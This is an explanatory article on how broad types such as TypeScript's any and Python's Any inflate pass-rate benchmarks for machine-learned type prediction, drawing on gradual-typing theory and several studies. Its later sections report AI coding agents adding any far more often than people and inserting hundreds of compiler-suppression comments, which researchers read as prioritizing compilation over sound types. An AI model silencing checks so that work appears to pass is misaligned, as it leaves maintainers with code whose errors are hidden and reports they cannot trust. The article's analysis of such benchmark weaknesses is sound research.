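# How any and other broad types distort benchmarks of machine-learned type annotation

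## What is type prediction, and why does any pass the type checker?

Type prediction is the task of guessing which type annotations a program should have, usually with a machine-learning model trained on code that programmers annotated by hand. A type annotation is a label in the source code that states what kind of value a variable, function parameter or function result may hold, such as a number or a list of strings. JavaScript and Python run without type annotations, and much existing code in both languages has none. Annotations are useful mainly to a type checker, a program that reads source code without running it and reports where the code uses a value in a way its type does not allow.

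In Java or C++ the check is compulsory, and a program that fails it normally does not run. Python checks types while the program runs. According to *Type system concepts*, a chapter of Python's typing specification, every value has a type at runtime, and an impossible operation such as adding a number to a string fails when the program attempts it. *Refined Criteria for Gradual Typing* (Siek, Vitousek and colleagues, 2015) gives an example of a mistake that an earlier check would catch. A greatest-common-divisor function should return three numbers but returns two on one of its paths. Without annotations, the mistake stays hidden until a call takes that path. If the function's header declares the result as `Tuple[int,int,int]`, the checker reports the mistake before the program runs.

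Gradual typing is a language design that makes type annotations optional and lets typed and untyped code mix. Siek and Taha coined the term in 2006. In Python, an annotation can even cover part of a data structure, fixing the type of a dictionary's keys and leaving its values open. Mypy is a widely adopted checker for Python's annotations. TypeScript, an extension of JavaScript that compiles to JavaScript, is also gradually typed. All such systems need a type for the parts whose types nobody has specified. This type is written `?` in the theoretical literature, `Any` in Python and `any` in TypeScript.

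In the original theory, this unknown type came with a runtime check on values passing from untyped into typed code, so passing a string to an integer parameter would cause an error. Mypy and TypeScript have no such check, so nothing tests a wrong annotation again once the type checker has accepted it. Nsofor and Greenman (2025), in *Toward a Corpus Study of the Dynamic Gradual Type*, call this design optional typing and describe it as the most popular choice among gradually typed languages.

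### Inference, prediction and migration

Type inference is older than type prediction and does a different job. It computes types that the program already fixes implicitly. For example, `n = 1` implies that `n` holds an integer. In languages built around inference, an expression often has a principal type, the most general one that fits, so there is a single right answer. Hellendoorn, Bird and colleagues, in *Deep learning type inference*, name two obstacles to inference in JavaScript: duck typing, where any object with the right methods will do, whatever its class, and `eval`, which runs code that the program has put together as text.

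A type predictor instead guesses, partly from evidence that suggests a type without proving it, such as a variable's name. Often more than one guess is defensible. *Do Machine Learning Models Produce TypeScript Types That Type Check?* (Yee and Guha, 2023) gives the example `function f(x) { return x+x; }`, whose parameter could be a number or a string, since `+` adds numbers and concatenates strings. A guess can be wrong, but a checker can often verify a type that it could not have inferred. Hellendoorn and colleagues used this fact to combine their model, DeepTyper, with a compiler. Together, the two supplied more than 4,000 annotations that inference alone could not, with a precision above 95%.

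Type migration is the larger job of turning a whole untyped program into a typed one, and annotations may not be enough for it. Yee and Guha show a common JavaScript habit, building an object in steps:

```js
var point = {};
point.x = 42;
point.y = 54;
```

TypeScript infers from the first line that `point` has no properties, so it rejects the next two lines. The annotation `{x?: number, y?: number}`, which makes both properties optional, is correct but awkward. Rewriting the code with a class is better. The annotation `any` also passes the type checker, but it conveys no information about `point`. Work of this sort is slow in a large codebase. Engineers at Airbnb took more than two years to annotate 6 million lines of JavaScript, which partly explains the interest in automating annotation.

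DeepTyper, an early model, was a recurrent neural network that read a program as a sequence of tokens and chose a type for each identifier from a fixed list of 11,830. It could not name a class that first appeared in the program under analysis, and it gave 15.4% of variables different types in different places. LambdaNet, a graph neural network, worked from a graph of the relations between variables (assignments, calls, field accesses, similar names). It made one prediction per variable and could pick types that the project itself defined. InCoder is a large language model trained to fill gaps in code with the most likely text. It was not designed for TypeScript annotations, and TypeScript made up only about 4.5 GB of its 159 GB of training code, but it can fill a gap after a parameter's colon as it would any other. The text it produces there may not be a type, so a tool has to filter the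 output. Newer general-purpose language models can also return a whole file with annotations in place.

A JavaScript project being migrated to TypeScript often has no human annotations to compare predictions with, so Yee and Guha argue for checking whether the annotated code passes the type checker. The resulting score is a pass rate, the share of files, packages or snippets in which the checker reports no error. One bad annotation is enough to fail a package, but the test is only as strict as the checker, which makes a large exception for `any`.

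### The rule that lets any stand for every type

Much of a type checker's work is deciding whether a value of one type may go where the program expects another. Ordinarily this works in only one direction, so a dog can go where the program expects an animal, but not the reverse. TypeScript's *Type compatibility* describes assignment as ordinary subtyping with some extra rules, one of which allows assignment both to and from `any`. The rule covers every type, except that `any` cannot be assigned to `never`, the type that contains no values. The programmer Marijn Haverbeke describes `any` as both a supertype and a subtype of every other type.

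The checker also permits every operation on a value of type `any`:

```ts
function shout(s: any) {
  return s.toUppercase();
}
```

The method name is misspelt (JavaScript's method is `toUpperCase`, with a capital C), so the function will crash on every string, but the checker reports no error. It also accepts the call `shout(42)` and, because the result has type `any`, allows the result to be stored in a variable declared as a number. If the first line declared `s: string`, the checker would reject both the misspelling and the call with 42.

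TypeScript has another type that accepts every value, `unknown`, and the two are easy to confuse because the same things can flow into them. The difference lies in what can come out:

```ts
function shout(s: unknown) {
  return s.toUpperCase();
}
```

Here the spelling is right and the checker still reports an error, since `unknown` covers numbers and nulls as well as strings. The programmer first has to narrow the type, for example with the test `typeof s === "string"`, and inside that test the call is legal. A type of this sort, which contains every value but permits almost no operation until the code narrows it, is a top type. Python's top type is `object`:

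```python
def shout(s: object) -> str:
    t = s.upper()
    return t
```

Mypy rejects the second line, because not every Python object has a method `upper`. Replace `object` with `Any` and the error disappears. (TypeScript has a type named `object` as well, but it means something narrower: TypeScript's *More on Functions* defines it as any value that is not a primitive, so it excludes strings and numbers.)

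The Python specification explains why `object` and `Any` behave so differently despite looking similar. `object` denotes the known set of all Python objects, so an operation on it must be valid for every member. `Any` denotes a particular set that the checker cannot identify. Under the specification, a checker should not report an error if `Any` could stand for a type that would avoid it, and one can imagine such a type for almost any operation.

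The checker also doesn't require a single type to support every use of an `any` value. The mypy manual page *Dynamically typed code* has a function that calls a method `foobar` on its parameter `x`, indexes `x` with 3, calls `x` as a function, passes it to `open` as a file name, and returns it as an integer. Mypy accepts every line, though it is hard to think of a sensible value that could do all this.

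The designers made this relation, called consistency, non-transitive so that the check can still catch errors. If it were transitive, an integer would fit a string, because an integer fits `Any` and `Any` fits a string. Two types are consistent if they agree wherever neither contains the unknown type, `Any`. `int` is therefore consistent with `Any`, and `Any` with `str`, but `int` is not consistent with `str`. The checker reports a direct clash between two known types, but not one that passes through `Any`.

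Several other annotations include `any`, some of them implicitly. `any[]` requires an array but lets its elements have any type. In Python, a bare `list` means `list[Any]`. TypeScript's `Function` accepts any function, and the checker allows calls to it with any arguments and gives the result the type `any`. Yee and Guha group `any`, `any[]` and `Function` together as trivial annotations, which constrain almost nothing. `any[]` and `Function` do rule out some values (a number cannot go where the program expects an `any[]`), but a programmer learns little from them.

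### The static gradual guarantee

So far this shows only that `any` silences particular errors. The gradual guarantee is a stronger statement, about whole programs. Siek and colleagues proposed it as a criterion in 2015 because they thought the term "gradual typing" had come to cover nearly every mixture of static and dynamic checking. It has one part about running programs and another about checking them. Pass rates involve only the second, the static gradual guarantee, under which a program that passes the type checker still passes when its annotations are made less precise.

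"Less precise" has an exact meaning. Write T ⊑ T′ for "T is at least as precise as T′". Three rules define the relation:

- T ⊑ `?` for every type T.
- B ⊑ B for every basic type B, such as `int` or `bool`.
- A function type is at least as precise as another if its parameter type and its result type both are.

A program e is at least as precise as a program e′, written e ⊑ e′, if the two are identical except for their annotations and each annotation in e is at least as precise as its counterpart in e′. The theorem is that if e ⊑ e′ and e has type T, then e′ has some type T′ with T ⊑ T′.

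Siek and colleagues call this part easy to prove by induction. The main step concerns function calls, where the checker for their small language makes two tests. The thing called must be a function or have type `?`, and the argument's type must be consistent with the parameter's type. If some annotations become less precise, a function type either stays a function type or becomes `?`, and the checker allows calls on both. Two consistent types also stay consistent, because a basic type can only stay the same or become `?`, which is consistent with everything. The same argument applies to the parts of function types. Making annotations less precise therefore never makes a passing test fail, though it can make a failing test pass.

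Adding annotations, by contrast, is guaranteed to keep a program passing the type checker only if the annotations are correct, meaning that they agree with some fully annotated version of the program that passes. If a programmer declares that the greatest-common-divisor function returns a pair when it returns three numbers, the checker must reject the program.

In a benchmark, a predictor may write annotations at a fixed set of sites in a program. Each annotation T satisfies T ⊑ `?`, so the annotated program is at least as precise as the one with `?` at every site. Hence, if some choice of annotations at those sites passes the checker, `any` at every site passes too.

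The all-any baseline is a predictor that fills in every annotation with `any`, regardless of the code. In a language where the static gradual guarantee holds, its output passes the type checker on every file where another predictor's output does, so no predictor that only fills in annotations can have a higher pass rate. This argument does not cover migration tools that also rewrite code or add class definitions, because they change more than the annotations.

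A model can also raise its pass rate by falling back on `any` only some of the time. Suppose each precise guess has a 95% chance of causing no error, and that these chances are (unrealistically) independent. A package with 50 guesses then passes with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If the model writes `any` at 30 of those sites and keeps its guesses at the other 20, the probability rises to 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The model is no better at predicting types; it makes fewer precise guesses, and the pass rate does not record where it wrote `any` instead.

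### Where the guarantee stops

Siek and colleagues proved the theorem for the Gradually Typed Lambda Calculus, a small language with functions and a few constants. They left open whether it can hold for a full language with features such as type inference and recursive types, and they collected designs that break it. One is an early design by Siek and Taha with mutable references, which are cells whose contents a program can overwrite. In that design, a program that passes a cell holding an integer through two functions works if both parameters have the type "reference to `int`" or both have the type `?`. It fails if one parameter is "reference to `int`" and the other is "reference to `?`", although that version is less precise than the first. This breaks the guarantee, but the program with `?` at every site still passes, and the all-any baseline depends only on that case.

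The guarantee is only a goal in the languages people use. The Python specification says that removing annotations should not produce new type errors, but it calls this a useful guideline, not a strict requirement. TypeScript's rules contain at least one exception, because a value of type `any` cannot be assigned to `never`, a type programmers use to confirm that they have covered every case. If a parameter can only be `"circle"` or `"square"`, and the code has dealt with both, the checker gives whatever is left the type `never`, and the code can pass it to a library function that accepts only `never`. If the parameter is annotated as `any` instead, what is left has type `any`, which the function does not accept, so the less precise annotation introduces a type error. I don't expect untyped JavaScript to contain much code of this kind, but the example shows that the ceiling is approximate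 in TypeScript.

Some errors do not come from annotations, so writing `any` at every annotation site cannot remove them. Even in the small calculus, applying the increment function to the constant `true` is an error, and that program has no annotations to weaken. In an example from the mypy manual, `num = 1` is followed by `num = 'x'`, and the checker infers an integer from the first line and rejects the second. Importing a name that does not exist in its module also fails. The all-any baseline therefore passes fewer than 100% of files in general. Its pass rate also depends on which sites the predictor may fill. The `point` object passes if the predictor can annotate the variable `point`, but Yee and Guha's front end for InCoder annotates only function parameters. A predictor with that restriction could write `any` everywhere it was allowed to and still not remove the object's two errors.

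Pass rates also depend on the checker, its version and its settings, and changing the settings does not always have the expected effect. In a blog post on TypeScript, Huon (2025) describes an array that starts empty and later receives a number. The inferred type is `any[]` under the laxest combination of two compiler options and `number[]` under the strictest. With only one option on, it is `number[]` or `never[]`, depending on which, and an array of type `never[]` accepts no elements, not even one of type `any`. Version 2.0 of the Python type checker mypy, released on 6 May, changed several defaults, including one that affects how it infers types from assignments in other scopes (mypy, 2026).

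### How any enters without being written

A program can be full of `any` although nobody typed the word. In both languages the most common route is a function parameter with no annotation. TypeScript's *noImplicitAny*, the reference page for the compiler option of that name, gives this example:

```ts
function fn(s) {
  console.log(s.subtr(3));
}
fn(42);
```

The checker has no information from which to infer the type of `s`, so it assigns `any` and reports neither the misspelt method nor the call with a number.

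Mypy also uses `Any` for the missing arguments of a generic type, such as the element type of a bare `list`. An attribute of an `Any` value, or the result of calling one, is usually `Any` too, so a single unannotated parameter can spread `Any` through a good deal of code. If mypy cannot find type information for an imported package and the user has told it to ignore the problem, functions from that package also have the type `Any`. According to Yee and Guha, type information is similarly lost between modules in JavaScript projects that use the older CommonJS module system.

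Nsofor and Greenman extracted type signatures from the Python files of 221 projects that use mypy and found 318,564 lines containing `Any`. Many of these came from methods whose first argument had no annotation. After they removed those lines and the duplicates, 41,447 remained.

Besides treating missing annotations as `Any`, mypy by default skips the body of any function that has no annotations. For example, it reports no error in an unannotated function whose body contains `1 + 'x'`. If a parameter of that function is annotated with `Any`, mypy checks the body and finds the error. The theoretical calculus defines a missing annotation and an explicit `?` as the same thing, but mypy's default settings treat them differently, so leaving a function unannotated is even less likely to produce an error than writing `Any` on it. A benchmark that uses these settings can therefore reward a predictor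 for making no prediction. The option `--check-untyped-defs` makes mypy check these bodies too.

TypeScript, by contrast, can reject missing annotations. With `noImplicitAny` on, the compiler reports an error wherever it would otherwise have inferred `any` for lack of information. For the function above, it reports that parameter `s` implicitly has an `any` type, but it doesn't report the misspelt method. If the programmer writes `s: any`, the error goes away and the misspelling stays. Exploring JS, a site that hosts books on JavaScript and TypeScript, gives a similar example in which the compiler rejects `hello(name)` and accepts `hello(name: any)`. The option applies only to omitted annotations, on the theory that a programmer who writes `any` has made a decision. That seems reasonable for a human author, but the compiler also accepts `any` from a model that wrote it because it had no better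 guess.

This now affects most new projects, because Microsoft made the compiler's `strict` mode the default in TypeScript 6.0, released in March 2026. The TypeScript team's proposal for the change lists `noImplicitAny` among the settings that come with it. A file with unannotated parameters could pass under the old default, but the compiler now reports an error for each parameter whose type it cannot infer. Annotating the parameter as `any` removes the error. Mypy's strict mode also allows an explicit `Any`, although its dozen or so flags forbid unannotated functions and bare generic types and extend checking to every function body.

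## How much any did TypeScript models produce when researchers counted it?

In 2023 Yee and Guha ran three type predictors on several hundred JavaScript packages and counted the trivial annotations (`any`, `any[]` and `Function`) in the files that then passed the TypeScript compiler. Trivial annotations made up about 60% of the annotations in those files for DeepTyper, 40% for InCoder and 25% for LambdaNet.

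Yee and Guha counted `any` to check their own proposal, which was to score type predictors by pass rate. Earlier papers had used accuracy, the share of top guesses identical to what a programmer had written. DeepTyper scored 56.9% and LambdaNet 64.2%. InCoder's type predictions had been tested only on the return types of 469 Python functions, where it scored 58.1%. Since `any` makes code easier to compile, Yee and Guha also had to ask how many of the passing annotations would be useful to a programmer.

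### From JavaScript package to compiler output

Their tool, TypeWeaver, takes a JavaScript package and the output of a type predictor, and finishes by running the TypeScript compiler. The packages came from the 1,000 most downloaded on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, as of August 2021, and all their dependencies. The researchers dropped packages whose original source they couldn't obtain, packages that share a repository with others, packages of more than 10,000 lines, and packages with a dependency that had no type declarations. They also deleted the test code. That left 513 packages with a total of 4,162 files and 226,132 lines. About 90% of the packages have fewer than 1,000 lines. Of the 513, 371 already had declaration files, which list the types of a package's public functions separately from its code. The other 142 had never had types.

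Each package then went through four steps:

1. A conversion tool rewrote the package's CommonJS imports and exports in the newer ECMAScript notation, because the compiler gives the type `any` to whatever a CommonJS `require` call returns.
2. The model predicted types, and TypeWeaver kept only its top guess for each site.
3. TypeWeaver put the guesses into the code. DeepTyper and LambdaNet output lists of types, which the tool matched to variables, function parameters and function results. From InCoder's text, the tool kept an opening stretch if it was a syntactically valid type.
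4. The compiler checked the result and reported errors.

The researchers left the compiler's `--strict` flag off because they expected the task to be hard enough without it. The same files would probably pass less often under TypeScript 6.0, which turns strict mode on by default.

### Pass rates, trivial annotations and agreement

| | DeepTyper | LambdaNet | InCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages that pass | 20.7% (95 of 460) | 8.9% (39 of 439) | 19.1% (94 of 493) |
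| Files with no errors | 43.4% (746 of 1,720) | 25.2% (731 of 2,905) | 69.2% (2,569 of 3,710) |
| Trivial annotations in those files | about 60% | about 25% | about 40% |
| Agreement with human types other than `any` | 32.1% (117 of 364) | 41.5% (157 of 378) | 27.3% (51 of 187) |

For the last row, Yee and Guha had the compiler generate declaration files for the migrated packages, which it can do even when a package has errors. They compared the function signatures in those files with the human-written ones, skipping places where the human type was `any`. A match had to be exact, so `string | number` and `number | string` counted as different.

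LambdaNet agrees with human programmers most often but has the lowest score on both compiler pass rates. Differences in how often the models made trivial annotations may explain this. A specific guess can match the human type, but a wrong one can cause a compiler error, often several, because each use of the variable can conflict with it. A guess of `any` never counts as a match in this comparison, but it almost never causes an error. LambdaNet made specific guesses more often than the other two models, and more than half of those compared with a human type did not match. Its packages produced 41,148 errors, or about 14 per file, compared with about 4 per file for each of the others.

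The package rate is lower than the file rate because one error anywhere fails a package, while its other files can still pass. The researchers prefer the file rate because a programmer can set the error-free files aside and work on the rest. But it pools files from all packages, so large packages dominate it. The results look worse than 69% when counted package by package. For every model, most packages had errors in most or all of their files.

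### Three models and the question of cause

The table does not prove that `any` raises pass rates. The package pass rates and trivial shares rank the models in the same order (DeepTyper, InCoder, LambdaNet), but two unrelated rankings of three models would match by chance one time in six. The file pass rates follow a different order, since InCoder has far more error-free files than DeepTyper but fewer trivial annotations. The models also differ in design, size, training data and the places they annotate, each of which could affect the pass rate. The static gradual guarantee explains why `any` rarely adds an error, but not how much of DeepTyper's lead over LambdaNet comes from `any`. Measuring that would require changing only the trivial annotations while keeping the other predictions fixed.

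The module conversion comes a little closer to such an experiment. Yee and Guha ran the whole evaluation before and after the conversion, which removed much of the `any` that CommonJS imports introduce. The share of packages that pass fell from 25.4% to 20.7% for DeepTyper and from 21.3% to 19.1% for InCoder, but rose slightly for LambdaNet, from 8.4% to 8.9%. DeepTyper's agreement with human types rose from 28.7% to 32.1%, even though fewer of its packages passed.

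The largest drops were in packages that had dependencies and had never had types, where DeepTyper fell from 28.2% to 12.8% and InCoder from 23.1% to 10.3%. These percentages come from about 39 packages, so each drop is five or six packages. Besides changing `any`, the conversion also broke some imports, the models ran again on the altered code, and a few packages made it through the tool in only one of the two versions. The drops are what one would expect if `any` from imports had been hiding errors, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how many.

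### Wrong types that passed

The researchers also read some of the output by hand, and in three packages they found annotations that were wrong or uninformative but caused no error.

The first package, `decamelize`, turns camel-case names into lowercase ones. It contains a helper function stored in a constant, and LambdaNet annotated it like this (with the helper's long name shortened):

```ts
const helper: Function =
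  (decamelized: string, separator: number) => { ... }
```

The separator is a string, and another part of the package calls the helper with two strings. The compiler reports no error at that call because it checks the call against the constant's type, `Function`, which accepts any arguments. The body causes no error either, since it only joins the separator to other strings and JavaScript allows joining a number to a string. DeepTyper got both parameters right but annotated the constant itself as `string`, so the compiler reported two errors, one where the code assigns a function to the constant and one where it calls the constant. DeepTyper therefore failed on this function, while the model that got a parameter type wrong passed.

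In `ieee754`, which reads and writes floating-point numbers, InCoder matched the human annotations for four of the six parameters of `write`. It annotated the buffer as `Buffer`, a subtype of the human answer `Uint8Array` that is also valid, and the number to be written as `any`. The function passes type checking, but a later call with a string in place of that number would pass too and could fail when the program runs. DeepTyper's version fails type checking because it declares the constant that holds the function as `void`, the return type for functions that return nothing. It also wrongly declares a boolean parameter as `number`, but the compiler doesn't report this mistake because `number` is compatible with the function's body.

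No trivial annotation is involved in the third case, from `@gar/promisify`. The function expects another function as its argument, and LambdaNet declared that argument as a string. In simplified form:

```ts
export default function (thing: string) {
  if (typeof thing === 'function') {
    return promisify(thing);
  }
  throw new TypeError('not a function');
}
```

A string can never pass the `typeof` test, so the compiler gives `thing` the type `never` inside the branch. Because `never` is assignable to every type, the call to `promisify` type-checks. Yet every call that respects the annotation skips the branch and throws the exception. The annotation is specific and plainly wrong, but it still passes the type checker, so a benchmark that forbade `any` would still have this weakness.

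A fourth package, `array-unique`, failed with an error that `any` would have prevented. It uses one variable, `i`, first as a counter in one loop and then to iterate over property names, which are strings, in another. LambdaNet declared `i` as a number, which caused an error in the second loop. Declaring it as `string` would cause one in the first. `any` works for both loops, and so, according to the authors, does `number | string`. The proper fix is to use two variables, but none of the tested models could rewrite code.

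### What the trivial share leaves out

The shares of trivial annotations cover only error-free files. They are probably higher than the shares in each model's full output, because a wrong specific type is more likely than `any` to exclude its file from the count. The effect could be large for LambdaNet, since three quarters of its files had errors.

Some of the trivial annotations came from TypeWeaver rather than the models. DeepTyper often predicted a type named `complex`, which Yee and Guha did not believe meant complex numbers, and TypeWeaver replaced it with `any`. Each `complex` would otherwise have caused an error as an unknown name, so the replacement raised both DeepTyper's pass rate and its share of trivial annotations. LambdaNet predicted `Array` without an element type, which TypeScript does not allow, and TypeWeaver changed it to `any[]`. That is a fair translation of the prediction,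 whereas replacing `complex` with `any` turned an uninterpretable prediction into one that the compiler accepts. Yee and Guha do not report how many annotations either rule changed. *TypePro* (2026), a type predictor built on large language models, instead replaces a misspelt type name with the most similar name in a collection of known types, which keeps the answer specific but may make it wrong.

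InCoder's 40% is a share of function parameters, whereas the figures for DeepTyper and LambdaNet also include variables and function results. TypeWeaver's front end for InCoder left variables and function results unannotated, and the compiler inferred their types from the code, so InCoder could not add a wrong annotation there. Both of the DeepTyper failures described above, the helper declared as a `string` and the function declared as `void`, were annotations on constants, which InCoder did not annotate. Part of InCoder's high file rate may therefore come from adding fewer annotations, and its pass rates are not directly comparable with those of the other two.

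The file rates also cover different files. Each tool's package rate leaves out packages that made it crash or run out of time, and its file rate presumably does the same. DeepTyper's file rate is based on 1,720 files and LambdaNet's on 2,905, but the two have almost the same number of error-free files, 746 and 731. Measured against all 4,162 files in the dataset, both come to about 18%, and InCoder to about 62%. Counting a crash as a failure is harsh on a research prototype, but it cuts DeepTyper's lead over LambdaNet from 18 points to almost nothing. It matters less for packages, where the rates over all 513 would be 18.5% for DeepTyper, 7.6% for LambdaNet and 18.3% for InCoder.

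One package, `regenerate-unicode-properties`, had a large effect on the file rates. It has more than 400 of the 544 files in its category (packages with dependencies that had never had types). Before the module conversion, each of its files produced an error with InCoder, and InCoder's rate in the category was 11%. After the conversion they all passed, and the rate was 89%. Without this package, the 89% would be 52% at most, and InCoder's overall rate would fall from 69% to about 65%. LambdaNet's total for the category is 534 files, which must include nearly all of the package, but only 25 files passed, so most of the package counts as failures. DeepTyper's total is 121, so most of the package is missing from its results. Removing the package does not change the order of the three models, but readers of a benchmark that reported only the pooled rate could not see how much one package affects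 it.

### Errors that any could not remove

Yee and Guha sorted the errors by the codes that the compiler attaches to them. The table below combines two codes for missing properties:

| Compiler error | DeepTyper | LambdaNet | InCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property does not exist on the type | 2,697 | 24,512 | 7,038 |
| Value does not fit the type it is assigned to | 1,429 | 4,709 | 176 |
| Argument does not fit the parameter's type | 304 | 3,930 | 828 |
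| Expression is not callable | 977 | 529 | 26 |
| Comparison between types with no overlap | 145 | 1,046 | 110 |
| Generic type without its arguments | 1 | 630 | 95 |
| Unknown name | 217 | 598 | 2,094 |
| Wrong number of arguments in a call | 330 | 1,234 | 1,200 |
| Module not found | 375 | 432 | 371 |
| Other | 1,089 | 3,528 | 2,557 |
| Total | 7,564 | 41,148 | 14,495 |

`any` helps in the first six rows, which account for 73% of DeepTyper's errors, 86% of LambdaNet's and 57% of InCoder's. These percentages are upper limits on the share of errors `any` could remove, because some errors, such as InCoder's from the `point` object, come from places the model never annotates.

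No type annotation can fix a missing module error, because the module conversion produced incorrect code that refers to a file that isn't there. Annotations can rarely fix calls with the wrong number of arguments either. JavaScript lets a program call a two-parameter function with one argument, but TypeScript doesn't, even if both parameters have the type `any`. Together these two kinds of error make up 9% of the errors for DeepTyper, 4% for LambdaNet and 11% for InCoder. Unknown names are harder to classify. If the name is a type that the model invented, replacing it with `any` would remove the error, but if it's a variable, no annotation helps.

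None of this gives the pass rate of the all-`any` baseline, which depends on how many files contain at least one irremovable error, because the table counts errors without showing how they are spread across files. The study did not include such a baseline, though it would be easy to add. Yee and Guha's *Do Machine Learning Models Produce TypeScript Types That Type Check? (Artifact)* describes the accompanying software and data, which include the packages, the migrated code and the scripts, and let others plug in new predictors. Rerunning the three models would give slightly different numbers each time because their output is partly random, whereas a predictor that always outputs `any` would give the same numbers.

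In their discussion, Yee and Guha acknowledge that code may pass with trivial annotations of little benefit to the programmer, that passing does not make the types correct, and that `any` can hide errors that appear only at run time. They consider the pass rate an improvement over accuracy but not "the final word", and they suggest that later evaluations may need to run the migrated programs. The case for the pass rate is strongest for packages that have never had types, where accuracy can't be calculated. For other packages, LambdaNet's results make it hard to see why either number should replace the other.

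### Newer counts

DeepTyper dates from 2018, LambdaNet from 2020, and InCoder, a general code model, from the early 2020s. Their trivial shares are evidence of how a pass rate can mislead, but we can infer almost nothing from them about how much `any` a current model writes. Yee's 2024 dissertation also tested *StenoType*, a language model that generates new type definitions as well as annotations, partly on a subset of the TypeWeaver packages. Such a model can define a new type instead of using `any` when no existing type describes a value's structure.

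In *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Lee, Hassan and Hindle (2026) compared TypeScript pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that dealt with types, 545 by AI coding agents and 269 by people. The agents' pull requests added `any` 2.16 times on average, nine times the human average of 0.24. Cursor added about 2.5 uses of `any` for each one it removed and OpenAI's Codex about 2.3, while GitHub Copilot removed more than it added. Maintainers accepted 45.8% of the agents' pull requests and 25.3% of the humans', though the two groups may have worked on different tasks.

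The ninefold difference is per pull request, not per annotation. The average agent pull request also contained more kinds of advanced type features, between 5.5 and 6.7 depending on the agent, compared with 2.7 for humans. If agents simply write more type-related code per pull request, the difference per annotation is smaller than ninefold, perhaps much smaller. Lee and colleagues conclude that agents prioritize successful compilation over sound types. Their counts are consistent with that explanation but can't establish it, because they don't include what the compiler would have reported without the `any`.

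A count of `any` also misses other ways that current tools silence the compiler. In *AgenticTyper*, Pohle (2026) used agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add types to two company-owned JavaScript projects totalling 81,000 lines. The agents dealt with all 633 initial type errors in 20 minutes, for about $25, and inserted an average of 409 suppression comments, which tell the compiler to expect an error on the next line and not report it. Pohle judged 383 of these necessary because the agents were not allowed to change what the code did, and the agents marked suspected bugs for a person to review. The compiler's `noImplicitAny` option was still off at this stage, so parameters without annotations kept the type `any`. The compiler can therefore report no errors in a project that has hundreds of suppressed errors and an unknown number of untyped parameters, and a search for the word `any` would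 find neither.

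## What does agreement with human annotations reward?

To measure agreement with human annotations, researchers take code that programmers have annotated, remove the annotations, have a model predict them, and count how many predictions match the originals, known as the ground truth. This creates nearly the opposite incentive to a pass rate, because `any` rarely matches what a programmer wrote, so it usually earns no credit. A specific guess might match, and a wrong one scores no worse than `any` would. Broad types can still earn credit in a few ways, and most benchmarks leave out the places where the programmer chose `any`.

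### Exact match, base match and top-k accuracy

Exact match is the share of predictions identical to the ground truth. Base match compares only the outermost type, so `list[int]` matches `list[str]`. A function from the AllenNLP library shows how far apart the two can be. Aman, Asaduzzaman and Wang (2026), in *Typify*, use it to introduce their tool, which infers Python types by following how a project uses its functions and variables:

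```python
def get_trigger_dict(seqs, maps):
    merged_map = defaultdict(list)
    for seq in seqs:
        for trigger in seq:
            merged_map[trigger.lower()].append(trigger)
    for m in maps:
        for key, values in m.items():
            merged_map[key.lower()].extend(values)
    return merged_map
```

The table below compares the programmer's three annotations with the output of four tools. Pytype is Google's type checker. Type4Py uses a neural network to find similar code whose types are already known, and HiTyper combines static analysis with a neural network's predictions.

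| | `seqs` | `maps` | Result | Exact matches | Base matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | `list[list[str]]` | `list[dict[str, list[str]]]` | `dict[str, list[str]]` | | |
| Pytype | `Any` | `Any` | `dict[Any, list]` | 0 | 1 |
| HiTyper | `Any` | `Any` | `Any` | 0 | 0 |
| Type4Py | `list[dict[str, Any]]` | `list[dict[str, Any]]` | `dict[str, Any]` | 0 | 3 |
| Typify | `list[list[str]]` | `list[dict[str, list[str]]]` | `dict[str, list[str]]` | 3 | 3 |

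Type4Py's answer for `maps` is correct but incomplete, with `Any` in place of the innermost list. Its answer for `seqs` is wrong because it requires a list of dictionaries, while callers pass a list of lists. Both answers get full credit under base match and no credit under exact match.

Many tools return a ranked list of guesses. Top-k accuracy counts a site as correct if the ground truth is among the first k guesses. If a tool's guesses for `seqs` were `list[str]`, `list[list[str]]` and `dict`, in that order, it would be wrong at top-1 and right at top-3. Top-5 accuracy suits an editor that offers a menu of suggestions. A tool that writes annotations into a file can use only one guess per site, so only its top-1 accuracy matters.

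A model can get a respectable top-5 score by predicting only common types. In *Learning To Predict User-Defined Types*, Jesse, Devanbu and Sawant trained DiverseTyper, a TypeScript model, on about 13 million annotations. Of these, 16.2% are `string`, 10.2% `void`, 9.3% `number`, 7.1% arrays and 4.9% `object`. A predictor that always listed those five types, without reading the code, would have a top-5 accuracy of about 48% on data with that mix. One that always answered `string` would have a top-1 accuracy of about 16%.

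A tool that always answered `any` would score zero in Jesse and colleagues' evaluation, because they exclude `any`. Wei, Goyal and colleagues (2020) measured something close to this baseline in *LambdaNet* when they scored the TypeScript compiler's own inference. They describe the compiler as always correct when it infers a type, but it infers `any` for most variables. Its accuracy was 9.0%, against LambdaNet's 64.2%. Replacing the compiler's `any` answers with wild guesses would not have lowered its score.

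### Broad types that still count as correct

Under base match, `list[Any]` and a bare `list` both get full credit when the human annotation is `list[int]`. A tool can therefore get credit for every container in a program without predicting what any of them contains.

LambdaNet's evaluation builds this leniency into the ground truth. Wei and colleagues treat `List<number>` and `List<string>` as the same type, `List`, and collapse every function type into `Function`. Yee and Guha counted `Function` as a trivial annotation, but LambdaNet's evaluation scores it as fully correct even where a programmer specified a function's parameter and result types. This choice of labels probably explains some of LambdaNet's 25% share of trivial annotations, since the model could not give a more informative answer for functions.

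*TypeT5* (Wei, Durrett and Dillig, 2023), which describes a Python type predictor built on the language model CodeT5, uses a main metric that allows a different kind of broadness. This metric, adjusted accuracy, removes an outermost `Optional` before comparing types, because programmers use it inconsistently. `Optional[int]` allows an integer or `None`. A model could wrap every answer in `Optional` without lowering its score, although a strict checker would then reject code that uses the values without first ruling out `None`.

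Allamanis, Ducousso and colleagues (2020), in *Typilus*, tried to give credit for useful broader types and still withhold it from the broadest. Typilus is a graph neural network for Python. Its authors call two types neutral if replacing one with the other causes no type error, and they approximate this with a hierarchy of types ordered by subtyping. A prediction τₚ is neutral with the ground truth τ₉ if

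τ₉ <: τₚ and τₚ ≠ ⊤

where <: means "is a subtype of" and ⊤ is the type at the top of the hierarchy. Without the second condition, a predictor could answer ⊤ everywhere and be neutral every time. The condition covers only the prediction as a whole, though. The hierarchy assumes that `List[A]` is a subtype of `List[B]` whenever `A` is a subtype of `B`, so if `Any` sits above `int`, then `List[Any]` is neutral with `List[int]`.

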